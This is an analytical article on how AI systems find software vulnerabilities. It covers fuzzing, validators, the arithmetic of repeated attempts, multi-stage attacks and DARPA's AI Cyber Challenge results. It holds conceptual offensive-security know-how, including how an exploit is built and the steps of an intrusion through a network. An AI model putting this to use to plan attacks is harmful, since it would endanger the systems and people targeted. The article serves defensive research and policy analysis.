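# How AI Came to Find Software Vulnerabilities: Breadth, Persistence, Elite Insight and the Forecasts

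## What finding and exploiting a software vulnerability involves

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not, such as reveal another person's data or run the attacker's commands. Vulnerability research is the work of finding such flaws, proving that they are real and getting them fixed. Defenders do this work to repair software before anyone attacks it, while criminals, militaries and intelligence agencies do much of the same work to break in. For decades, people supplied the judgement and ordinary programs did the repetitive work. That began to change in 2024 and 2025, when systems built on large language models (programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and code, and can write both) started to find previously unreported flaws in real software.

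People disagree about how AI systems came to find software vulnerabilities. One view is that they did it mostly by looking in many places and trying repeatedly, with little of the insight that the field admires in its best people. Judging that view requires some knowledge of how vulnerabilities are found and exploited.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the main public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. This means an attacker can use it to leak data, alter data or put the system out of service. A fault that allows none of these, such as a misaligned button, is only a bug.

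### One flaw from start to finish

A hypothetical program called Postbox lets people leave each other short messages. Each message arrives as a number giving the length of the text, followed by the text itself. Postbox stores the text and sends a copy back so that the sender can check it. The code copies back as many characters as the number states, but the programmer forgot to compare that number with the length of the text that arrived. If a sender states 500 and writes only "hello", Postbox sends back "hello" and the 495 characters stored after it in the computer's memory, which may include part of somebody else's message.

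This mistake is common enough to have its own entry, *CWE-130*, in MITRE's public list of weakness types. The entry gives some two dozen real cases, with consequences ranging from leaked memory to attackers running their own code. The fix is a simple check of the stated length against the actual one. The most famous case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) recounts that a German graduate student working as an unpaid volunteer made the error, a British consultant approved the change, and thousands of large companies then used the code without anyone reviewing it. The flaw looked obvious after Neel Mehta of Google reported it in April 2014.

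Nobody knows in advance that Postbox has a flaw, so a researcher first has to decide whether to look for one. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study by Nosco, Marrero and other members of the US armed forces and the National Security Agency, gives the expected profit of looking as P = (L × V) − (T × S), where L is the likelihood of success, V the value of what one might find, T the time needed and S the skill level required. The formula is a rule of thumb, since nobody measures these quantities precisely. Postbox may well contain an easy flaw, but few people use it, so V is small. For a web browser, V is enormous, but L is small and T × S is very large. Because skilled researchers have limited time, they leave a lot of software unexamined.

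One way to find the flaw is to read the code, starting where outside data comes in and following that data to wherever the program uses it. Ptacek and Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, recommend looking there and write that vulnerabilities tend not to be in the obvious security parts of a program, such as password storage. In Postbox, a careful reader would follow the length number into the copying code and notice the missing check.

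The other way is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small piece of code that delivers the inputs to a chosen part of the program. Once someone has written the harness, the search runs with hardly any human effort, but obstacles can arise. If Postbox rejected every message with a wrong checksum (a number computed from the contents to detect damage), nearly all random messages would never reach the faulty code, and a hacker would have to modify the program to remove the check. Reading too much memory also does not always cause a crash, so the fuzzer may need extra tools to detect it.

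Either way, the researcher now has a candidate and must prove it. The suspicious line would be harmless if another part of Postbox discarded messages with absurd lengths. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real; here it would be one message with a false length, along with the extra text that came back. A validator is an automatic check that accepts or rejects candidates before anybody reports them. It matters a great deal to anyone who makes many guesses, because otherwise a human has to sort the good from the bad. A search's precision is the share of its reported vulnerabilities that prove real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in this field, grades systems by precision because a maintainer or reviewer can check each delivered result, whereas nobody knows how many flaws in real software a search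 has missed.

An exploit is an input or program that goes further than a proof and turns the vulnerability into an actual effect. For Postbox, it would collect leaked fragments until one contained something valuable, such as an administrator's password. Flaws that let an attacker run code are usually much harder to exploit, because modern systems have several barriers to stop attackers. A sandbox, for example, confines a program so that taking it over gives no access to the rest of the machine.

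RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* drew on rare access to more than 200 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists) and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. It found that a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days to build and that the flaws stayed undetected for 6.9 years on average, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Governments might want to keep vulnerabilities of this kind for themselves, so the figures may not apply to flaws in general.

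A working exploit rarely gives an attacker what they are after. Say the goal is the customer database of a company that runs Postbox. The leaked password opens the Postbox server, but the database is on another machine. The attacker has to learn how the internal network fits together, find a second machine that accepts the same password or has a flaw of its own, gain higher privileges there, and copy the data out without setting off an alarm. This is a multi-stage attack, in which each step depends on the ones before it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division into seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and action on objectives. It puts the hunt for vulnerabilities under weaponisation, so most of what the Postbox researcher has done so far falls within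 that one step.

Many of the remaining steps need no software flaw, only a reused password or a careless setting. Trial and error is also harder. A researcher with a private copy of Postbox can fail a thousand times and lose only time, but a failed step inside a live network may alert its defenders. Lbath and colleagues leave intrusion out of their survey, partly because it has no check of correctness comparable to the one for a single flaw. Attackers and testers can rehearse on a cyber range, a simulated network that records how far they get, though not every range has defenders who respond.

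An honest finder instead reports the flaw to the maintainers and, under coordinated disclosure, commonly gives them 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues point out that this arrangement assumes discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. But the security company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed within days of Google's report.

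The maintainers of Postbox then add the missing check, and an authorised organisation, often the supplier itself, publishes a CVE record, which is the flaw's entry in the public catalogue. Under the CVE Program's rules, two vulnerabilities get separate identifiers if they can be fixed independently and share one if they depend on each other. A flaw that nobody intends to disclose gets no identifier. The number of CVE records therefore reflects what people have found and published, and it can rise steeply without any change in how safe the software is.

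Computers can also remain vulnerable after a fix is published. Lbath and colleagues cite one study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability, and note that large organisations sometimes need over half a year to install a fix for client software on 90% of their computers.

### Who did the work, and what "elite" means

Before language models, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities took skilled people, who were scarce. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) expected human intelligence to remain necessary "for the foreseeable future" and pointed to the limited number of qualified experts. *Understanding Hackers’ Work* (2023), based on interviews with twelve security professionals, still described a chronic lack of white-hat hackers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to improve them.

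Organisations drew more people into the search with bug bounties, programmes that invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for pay. Newcomers learned the trade partly through capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which solving a prepared task reveals a secret string, the "flag". CTF tasks require techniques similar to those of real research, but contestants know that a flaw is there because somebody planted it. This difference matters for everything measured with such tasks.

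Nosco and colleagues sort people who find vulnerabilities into three ranks. Apprentices can run existing tools such as fuzzers, journeymen can also alter a program so that the tools work on it, and masters can build new tools for targets that existing ones can't handle. People in the field use "elite" more narrowly than "master", for researchers who break hardened browsers and phones, the products whose makers spend most on defence. These researchers compete at Pwn2Own, a contest held since 2007 in which entrants exploit widely used software and devices using previously unknown vulnerabilities. The French company Vupen, whose business was selling zero-days to police and intelligence agencies, won first prize there every year from 2011 to 2014. Its founders went on to start Zerodium, which published a price list running from $5,000 to $1.5 million per exploit.

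The knowledge behind such prices can be oddly specific. *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (Jericho, 2026) calls Thomas Ptacek an "old-school vulnerability researcher". His essay with Erin Ptacek describes top exploit developers who had learned in minute detail how computers draw fonts. They did so because browsers process font data that an attacker can control, and once an attacker had corrupted a browser's memory, the font code offered a way to take control of the browser. One veteran pointed out to the Ptaceks that some of these techniques have never been published.

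Their essay argues that most software owes its protection partly to sound engineering and partly to a "scarcity of elite attention". Talented people went where the status and money were, so large parts of less fashionable products had never been fuzzed, let alone examined by an expert. The essay also says that, over fifteen years of paid work in the field, the finds with the most impact "tended to be the boring ones", though this is recollection rather than a count.

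Nosco and colleagues had tested something close to it. They thought hackers had a bias towards picking one piece of software and studying it in depth. In November 2019 they set twelve people from US Cyber Command, in two teams of six, to work on an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for network routers. For four days one team studied two prominent components in depth while the other worked across about a thousand packages, doing the easy part of each and giving up quickly when stuck. Then the teams swapped methods. The researchers ran all the harnesses the teams had written, in three 24-hour trials. The harnesses written using the in-depth method found between 2 and 4 distinct bugs per trial, and those written using the broad method found between 23 and 49.

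The researchers concede that a thousand packages contain more bugs than two, but argue that real systems offer the same choice. Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The sample was small, the team leaders were also investigators who favoured roaming, and a program counted the bugs, few of which had been shown to be exploitable. Still, the gap is about tenfold, and it appeared among people, with no language model involved.

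### The claim in three parts

Most of the systems discussed here are agents, language models that plan and use tools over many steps. The agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that chooses targets, runs the model repeatedly and checks its output. The claim about these systems has three parts.

1. AI succeeded at discovery through breadth, meaning how many files, programs or websites it searched, and persistence, meaning how many attempts it made at each. Insight, or whatever raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, counted for less.
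2. Long multi-stage attacks stayed harder for AI than finding single flaws.
3. Forecasters who pictured an elite hacker misjudged both.

People's abilities tend to come together. We expect someone who can break a hardened browser to find a missing length check easily, and probably to know their way around a network too. A forecaster who reasons from such a person will expect AI to find new vulnerabilities late, once it has acquired a rare talent, and to carry out complete attacks soon after. If the claim is right, AI began finding new vulnerabilities earlier than that forecaster expected, and began carrying out long attacks later than expected.

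Each part can be true without the others. In discovery, for example, a system might search a million files but find vulnerabilities because its model is better, not because it searched so widely. Separating the two effects requires comparisons that change either the model or the number of attempts while holding the other fixed. The scaffold complicates this further, because a human designer who steers the system towards promising targets has supplied some of the insight.

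If breadth and persistence explain how AI finds vulnerabilities, AI might become capable of long attacks just as quickly, provided an agent can easily retry each step. The Ptaceks expect roughly this for layered defences, which they regard as one problem repeated several times. But AI could also have found vulnerabilities through brilliant insight and still struggled with long attacks, because an attack with twenty steps can fail at any of them, however clever each step is.

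Forecasters could have been wrong for a more ordinary reason, such as relying on tests of outdated models. They could also have pictured an elite hacker and still predicted roughly the right date. Comparing a dated prediction with what happened can show that a forecaster erred, but attributing the error to the image of the elite hacker also requires knowing the reasons the forecaster gave at the time.

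## The mathematics of repeated attempts

One formula connects breadth, persistence and insight, and shows when one can substitute for another. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of spotting the missing length check each time it reads Postbox's code. If the attempts are independent, the chance that two both miss it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, and the chance that all of n attempts miss it is 0.98^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 51% after 35 attempts and about 87% after 100.

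In general, if a single attempt finds bug i with probability p_i, then n independent attempts find it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding this up over all the bugs within the search gives the expected number of distinct bugs found:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) uses this sum for fuzzers, where an attempt is one generated input. For an agent, an attempt is one run. Breadth adds terms to the sum, persistence raises n, and insight raises p_i.

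Suppose a thousand programs contain one bug each, and one attempt on a program has a 2% chance of finding its bug. One attempt on each program finds 20 bugs on average, while 100 attempts on each of ten programs find fewer than nine. Later attempts on a program are less useful because its bug may already have been found, so it is better to move on while comparable programs remain. Nosco and colleagues saw this pattern among people. But this calculation treats all bugs as equally valuable, and someone who wants a way into one particular browser has no use for flaws in 999 other programs.

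Insight and persistence are nearly interchangeable while p_i is small. Raising the chance per attempt from 2% to 4% lifts the odds of success after 35 attempts from 51% to 76%, and doubling the attempts to 70 does the same. It is therefore hard to tell from a discovery alone whether insight or persistence produced it. More attempts can't make up for a p_i of zero, because 1 − (1 − 0)^n is 0 for every n, and they become impractical well before p_i gets that low. A 50% chance of success takes roughly 0.7 / p_i attempts, which is 35 at 2% but about 700,000 at one in a million.

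### Whether enough attempts can replace a better model

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Drew Breunig argues that security is becoming a matter of who spends more on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and providers charge for. To harden a system, defenders would have to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. He compares this to the "proof of work" behind some cryptocurrencies, where computers win by making more guesses at a numerical puzzle. His evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. The test supports his argument only indirectly, because it measured how far single long runs got through a simulated network attack, not how many new bugs repeated searches found.

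Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, rejects the analogy with proof of work. Enough guesses will always solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but he argues that repeated runs of a model on the same code eventually exhaust the lines of reasoning it can follow, after which only a better model helps. His example is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that can be understood only by combining several facts about the code. He reports that weak models sometimes flag one of these facts as a bug without understanding how they fit together. If he is right, p_i for this bug is zero for those models, even when their reports happen to mention the right lines. But he tested this informally and doesn't say how many runs he did.

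So the two disagree about whether p_i is above zero for the bugs that matter, and a run of failures can't settle that. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave small and large language models 32 independent attempts at each of a set of general computer tasks, none of them bug hunting. On one task a small model succeeded 0 times and a large one 26 times. A model with a 9% success rate would still fail all 32 attempts about one time in twenty, so the small model's chance on that task could be zero or about a ninth of the large model's.

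Across all the easier tasks, repeated attempts closed much of the gap between the small and large models. The better small model's success rate rose from 55% with one attempt to 84% with 32, while the large model's rose from 73% to 92%. With more attempts, a small model could solve many of the tasks it failed at first, but apparently not all of them.

### Why new bugs become expensive

Real bugs differ enormously in how hard they are to find, and this matters more than anything else in the calculation. A program might have ten bugs that each turn up in about one attempt in 100, ten more that turn up in one in 1,000, another ten in one in 10,000, and so on. A few hundred attempts will find most of the easiest ten. Finding most of the next ten takes ten times as many attempts, and each further group takes ten times as many again.

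Böhme and Falk found this pattern in fuzzing. They tested almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. Each additional bug required multiplying the number of inputs tried, but finding the same bugs sooner required only a proportional increase in inputs per minute. With 512 times the inputs per minute, a fuzzer could produce as many crashes in under a minute as one machine had produced in almost six hours.

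They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical in which Google has stopped finding new bugs after a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines. It then fuzzes for another month on 2.5 million machines, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would then find at most five more. This counts against the proof-of-work picture, since an attacker gains little by outspending a defender who has already searched with the same tool, although the attacker may need only one bug.

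The result rests on some simplifications. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of larger numbers of machines by rescaling the times from their existing runs, not by running more machines. They assumed that machines share discoveries without any loss, which overstates the benefit of adding machines. The exponential growth in the machines needed also depends on bug probabilities following a power law, with a few very easy bugs and a great many rare ones. It would not occur if all bugs were equally hard to find. Their data fit the power law well for most programs, but that assumption may not hold for every kind of search.

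The cost curve also applies only to a fixed tool. Security practitioners who commented on the paper noted that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude, because it changes many of the p_i at once. A new language model can do the same for an agent. When a search stops producing bugs, this shows only that one tool has stopped finding them in one target. Lbath and colleagues describe whether the software itself is running out of bugs as an open question. Another practitioner concluded that "fuzzing everything a little" would be worthwhile, and Böhme and Falk agree that modest effort finds most of the vulnerabilities in software nobody has fuzzed.

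Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the corresponding mathematics for language models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that all attempts fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over many problems falls far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems with a tiny chance of success on each attempt come to account for most of the remaining failures.

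If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time on average, and the expected share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). That is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If every problem had a p of exactly 50%, only about one in a thousand would remain unsolved after ten attempts. Applying the average success rate to every bug therefore overestimates how many bugs repeated attempts will solve.

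Two 2026 experiments with known vulnerabilities show the size of this error. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 200 tasks, each asking for an input that triggers a known flaw. One attempt at each task solved 23.5% of them. If every task had had a 23.5% chance, eight independent attempts would have solved about 88%, but they solved 63%. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) ran an agent twice on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent reproduced 56 flaws in the first run and 52 in the second. If every flaw had had the same chance within each run and the runs had been independent, the two runs together would have reproduced about 79 different flaws, but they reproduced 63. A third try at the failures added one more, and further tries added none.

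### Repeated runs of the same model

Runs of one language model share its training, instructions and scaffold, so if one run misses a bug, the next will probably miss it too. A fuzzer's random inputs mostly don't have this problem. The formula can account for it if p_i is the chance that this particular model, in this particular scaffold, finds bug i. Some of the p_i may then be zero because of how a person designed the search.

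*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the fuzzing study. Its system turns the fixes for old vulnerabilities into rules, uses the rules to pick out suspicious places in other code, and has a language model judge each place. Wu and colleagues ran it ten times on one version of Pillow, a Python image library, giving the model the same 8,115 places to judge each time.

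Each run flagged between 125 and 147 places, but not always the same ones. The ten runs together flagged 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. A typical run flagged 55% of the 243. If every place had had the same 55% chance of being flagged in each run, about one would have appeared in all ten runs and about one in only a single run. The second run would have added about 60 new places, but on average it added 32, and the third added 18. From this pattern the researchers estimate that the system could flag about 302 places, which would mean the ten runs missed about a fifth of them.

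They also found that verdicts within a single run were correlated. The model judged places in batches, and when verdicts changed between runs, several in the same batch tended to change together. A batch of ten judgements therefore gave less information than ten independent ones.

Other people later found and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but only five were in places the scaffold showed the model. A typical run flagged one of those five, and the ten runs together flagged four. For the other sixteen, p_i was zero, because the rules failed to pick out fourteen and a filter discarded two. Rerunning the model therefore helped only with vulnerabilities in the places it was shown.

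Wu and colleagues also found that ten runs of the small model covered 97% to 99% of what each of three newer, stronger OpenAI models flagged in a single run. The small model cost about $161 per run, and the most expensive of the newer ones about $900. This is weaker evidence for persistence than it looks, because the scaffold had already cut the job into narrow judgements about places selected by rules, and those rules drew on the insight of the people who fixed the older bugs. The flagged places were also unconfirmed, so several models may have made the same mistakes.

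Dependence between attempts can also help. Du and colleagues let an agent make up to eight attempts at a task one after another, with a record of what had gone wrong before. It solved 77% of the tasks, against 63% for eight separate attempts. Each failure made the next attempt more likely to succeed, so the agent was gaining some insight through persistence. The sequential version also used 753 runs instead of 1,600, though part of that saving came from stopping after a success, whereas all eight separate attempts ran on every task.

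### False alarms

The arithmetic so far assumes that the searcher recognises a bug when it finds one. Du and colleagues could assume this because their test environment ran each input and checked whether it triggered the flaw. A search of real code produces claims of bugs, many of which are wrong.

Suppose an agent examines 10,000 files, 20 of which contain a real bug. It has a 50% chance of flagging each buggy file and a 1% chance of flagging each sound one, so it will flag about 10 buggy files and 100 sound ones. Somebody then has to check about 110 reports to find 10 vulnerabilities, a precision of 9%. Precision is this low, even though the agent rarely flags a sound file, because sound files outnumber buggy ones by about 500 to one.

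If a validator keeps 90% of the true reports and 2% of the false ones, about nine true reports and two false ones remain. Precision rises to about 82%, but the validator discards one real bug.

Persistence makes the problem worse. If the agent searches the same files ten times and its false alarms are random, it will flag nearly all 20 buggy files but also about 950 sound ones, and precision drops to 2%. The same validator raises it only to about 49%, so a longer search needs a stricter check. Breadth also lowers precision when the search extends to code with fewer bugs.

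Searchers can filter out many false alarms by repeating a search and counting how often each finding comes back. In the same example, keeping only reports that appear in at least two of three runs would still leave about 10 true reports, but only about three false ones. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is only partly true. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had language models scan the same JavaScript code five times and compared the results with those of a conventional scanner. Of 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 that matched nothing, 80 appeared only once, but 22 appeared every time. Keeping only findings that appeared in all five runs would have raised the share that matched from 50% to 86%. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner. A finding without a match is not necessarily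 false, and in one case a model had probably exposed a gap in the scanner.

A model's own judgment is a weaker validator than a test that runs the program. Suvarna and colleagues asked their models to pick a successful attempt out of 32, using only the written record. On one task, a small model rated 31 of its attempts as successes when only one had succeeded. The large model was clearly better at choosing but still far from perfect. A small model that relies on repeated attempts to make up for its weakness is therefore also weak at recognising which attempt worked.

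Running the program gives firmer evidence but takes computing effort. When Wu and colleagues applied their system to 14 software projects, the model flagged 2,933 places in the code. By the time of their report, the validation stage had processed 2,125 of them. It rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable and obtained a crash or some other observable sign for 644. The other 382 were supported by an argument from the code but no observed effect. The remaining 808 had not been tested, so the limit was the computing effort available for checking.

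Some flaws also give a validator little to observe. A memory error often crashes the program, but a program that passes an outsider's text on as a command may appear to run normally, and the test will miss the flaw unless it is set up to check for the right signs. A validator that keeps 90% of true reports on average might keep nearly all of the memory errors and none of some other kind. The chance of a confirmed discovery of that other kind is then zero, even if the agent spots the flaw every time.

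### Long attacks

A search for bugs succeeds if any attempt succeeds, but a multi-stage attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the probabilities of its steps multiply. Breunig discusses a simulated attack with 32 steps. An attacker who gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 3.4% chance (0.9^32) of completing all 32. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%. The improvement from 90% to 99% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it makes completing the attack about twenty times as likely.

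Retrying each step is far more effective than repeating the whole attack. At 3.4% per attempt, it takes 37 complete attempts to reach a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing one retry per step raises the reliability of a 90% step to 99%, because both tries fail only 1% of the time. If an agent can retry freely, the theory gives no reason to expect long attacks to remain difficult for long.

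In a live network, where a failure may alert the defenders, some steps allow no second try. If each failure carries a risk d of ending the attack, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, a step with success chance p eventually succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p) × d). If p is 90% and d is 50%, the attacker has about a 95% chance of completing each step but only an 18% chance of completing 32 steps in a row. A failed exploit can also crash the target machine, which may permanently close that route.

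Retrying also depends on noticing failures. A search for a password file may find nothing because no such file exists or because the agent searched badly, and the mistake may show only ten steps later, if ever. Suppose the attacker has one spare try per step but notices only 80% of its failures. The chance of success per step is then 97.2%, and the chance of finishing is about 40%, compared with 72% if it noticed every failure.

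| What happens at each of the 32 steps | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| One try, 90% reliable | 3.4% |
| One try, 99% reliable | 72% |
| Two tries at 90%, attacker notices every failure | 72% |
| Two tries at 90%, attacker notices 80% of failures | 40% |
| Unlimited tries at 90%, each failure has a 50% risk of ending the attack | 18% |

These numbers are illustrations, and real success rates fall both above and below them. Networks often offer several ways forward, and two independent routes at 90% each are as good as one route with a retry. Steps also aren't independent. Suppose that in half of its runs an agent understands the network and succeeds at 99% of steps, while in the other half it is confused and succeeds at 81%. Its average per step is still 90%, but it completes about 36% of attacks instead of 3.4%, nearly all of them in the good runs. The kind of correlation that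 makes a repeated search less effective can therefore make a long attack more likely to succeed.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and retries help least with the hardest one. If 31 steps each succeed 99% of the time and the last succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time, and making the 31 easy steps perfect would raise that only to 10%. If a necessary step has no chance of success, the attack fails every time.

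## Contests and repeated-run experiments

Applying these formulas to a real search requires a value for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Nobody can measure p in ordinary software, because nobody knows how many bugs a search has missed. Testers therefore plant vulnerabilities, or use old ones that have already been fixed, so they can count failures as well as successes. The largest test of this kind was a public contest that ended in August 2025.

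### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, autonomous systems attacked each other's programs and defended their own. The programs were written only for the contest and ran on a specially built operating system, and no suitable language models were available yet. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) also banned human help, but its systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java, a task closer to ordinary security work.

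Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, based on the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' records. The group includes contest organisers and Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, so it knows the material well but has a stake in the contest.

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and nobody could touch the systems while they ran. The organisers sent out 53 challenges, each a version of a real project. The systems had 12 hours to search the whole codebase in a "full" challenge and six hours to examine one recent change to the code in a "delta" challenge.

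The organisers wrote most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the new versions could not have been in any language model's training data. They also supplied between one and 55 fuzzing harnesses per project. This was a considerable help, whereas Nosco's military hackers had to write their own.

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Teams also earned points for judging other people's bug reports and for linking related findings correctly. Slow submissions earned less. The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points, and valid but duplicate proofs did not count against accuracy. The contest was lenient towards guessing, probably more so than a maintainer who has to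 read the wrong reports would be.

### What the systems found and what it cost

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. At the award ceremony, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Andrew Carney gave these as 54 of 70 (77%) and 43 of 70 (61%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries an editor's note correcting the number planted to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. ARPA-H, the health agency that co-sponsored the contest, made the same correction in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, but DARPA's podcast *AIxCC*, released in September 2025, still used 70. DARPA gave no reason for the change beyond a review by the competition's administrator. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified,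 but it is a share of those planted. The share of identified vulnerabilities that were patched, 43 of 54, is 80%.

DARPA also credits the teams with analysing 54 million lines of code, but the 24 scored projects total fewer than 10 million lines, based on the sizes listed by Zhang and colleagues. The larger figure probably overstates the breadth of the analysis by counting some code many times, since seven of the challenges used versions of Wireshark, a network analysis program of 4.9 million lines.

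The teams spent $359,000 of the $945,000 available to them, including $82,000 on language models, so few of them can have lacked money for more attempts. DARPA's much-quoted average of about $152 is the cost per successful task, and a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. One vulnerability could produce many successes, especially when several teams found it. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 distinct planted vulnerabilities gives about $6,600 each, including the cost of patching. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

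The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. More than half of the 25 are arithmetic overflows or cases where a program runs out of memory or stack space (the area that keeps track of nested calls). These are worth fixing, but they are much less serious than the browser exploits on Zerodium's price list.

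### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

All seven systems ran fuzzers on many processors at once, and most also used language models to help the fuzzer. A model read the harness, worked out what kind of input the program expected and wrote a short script to produce suitable examples, which the fuzzer then varied. Some systems also detected when the fuzzer had stopped reaching new code and prompted a model for an input that would get past the obstacle.

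The second method started from the code. Models and conventional analysis tools listed suspicious places, a filter removed the weaker candidates, and an agent tried to build an input that would trigger the suspected bug at each remaining place. Several teams used results from each method in the other. For example, an input that reached the suspicious code without causing a crash could still be a good starting point for the fuzzer.

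To see how much the models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same vulnerabilities. They gave it the right harness each time, 16 processor cores and up to six hours, and counted a vulnerability as found if any of three runs found it. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow elaborate formats. The contest systems found 22 that this fuzzing missed, which leaves seven that neither found.

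Persistence alone, once a person had chosen the harness, was enough to find just over half of the planted vulnerabilities, partly because the organisers had included some easy ones to test patching. The other 22 needed inputs that random variation could hardly produce. Some lay behind compressed data, others behind encoded text or a file that had to be a valid spreadsheet, all harder versions of the checksum in Postbox. A language model can read the code that unpacks the file and write a file that passes, which raises the chance per attempt from almost zero to a useful level. This is insight in the sense used here, though of a fairly ordinary kind that most programmers would recognise.

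The contest also helped the models find the right place. Of the 22, 15 were in delta challenges, where the planted change was 163 to 1,407 lines long. The other seven came from searches of a whole codebase.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the gain over fuzzing. Their best evidence comes from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to parallel fuzzing and found several vulnerabilities that fuzzing had missed. The cause of the gain is harder to establish for other teams, because their systems mixed many techniques and kept incomplete logs. According to Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, the competitors had initially expected traditional program analysis to win.

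### What decided the scores

| Team | Final score | Recorded spending | Submissions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 89% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 95% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 89% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 43% |

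Spending and score did not consistently rise together. Team Atlanta spent the most and won, but the teams in second and third place each spent less than any of the three teams just below them. We can't tell from the table whether more attempts earned more points, because much of the difference between teams came from whether their software kept working. Trail of Bits stopped scoring after the third of seven phases and Theori after the fourth, while Team Atlanta ran to the end and built most of its lead in those later phases. Lacrosse was persistent, but it had nothing to move its effort elsewhere once a proof had succeeded. It produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability and then crashed after exhausting its resources.

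Trail of Bits took second place because Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Theori had more points before penalties but finished 8.7 points behind.

Some failures came from validators that discarded correct answers. One planted flaw in systemd, a basic component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only the second time it processed the input. The organisers ran every input 100 times, but some systems ran theirs only once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

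Validators also accepted incorrect patches. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities and working proofs to a general coding agent and to a simple agent specialised in security patches. The agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers judged 46 of them to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause.

### Before and after the final

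The semifinal, in August 2024, had tested nearly 40 systems on modified versions of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities, patched 15 and found one real bug, in SQLite. Carney's slides give the number planted as 59, so the systems found 37% of them and patched 25%.

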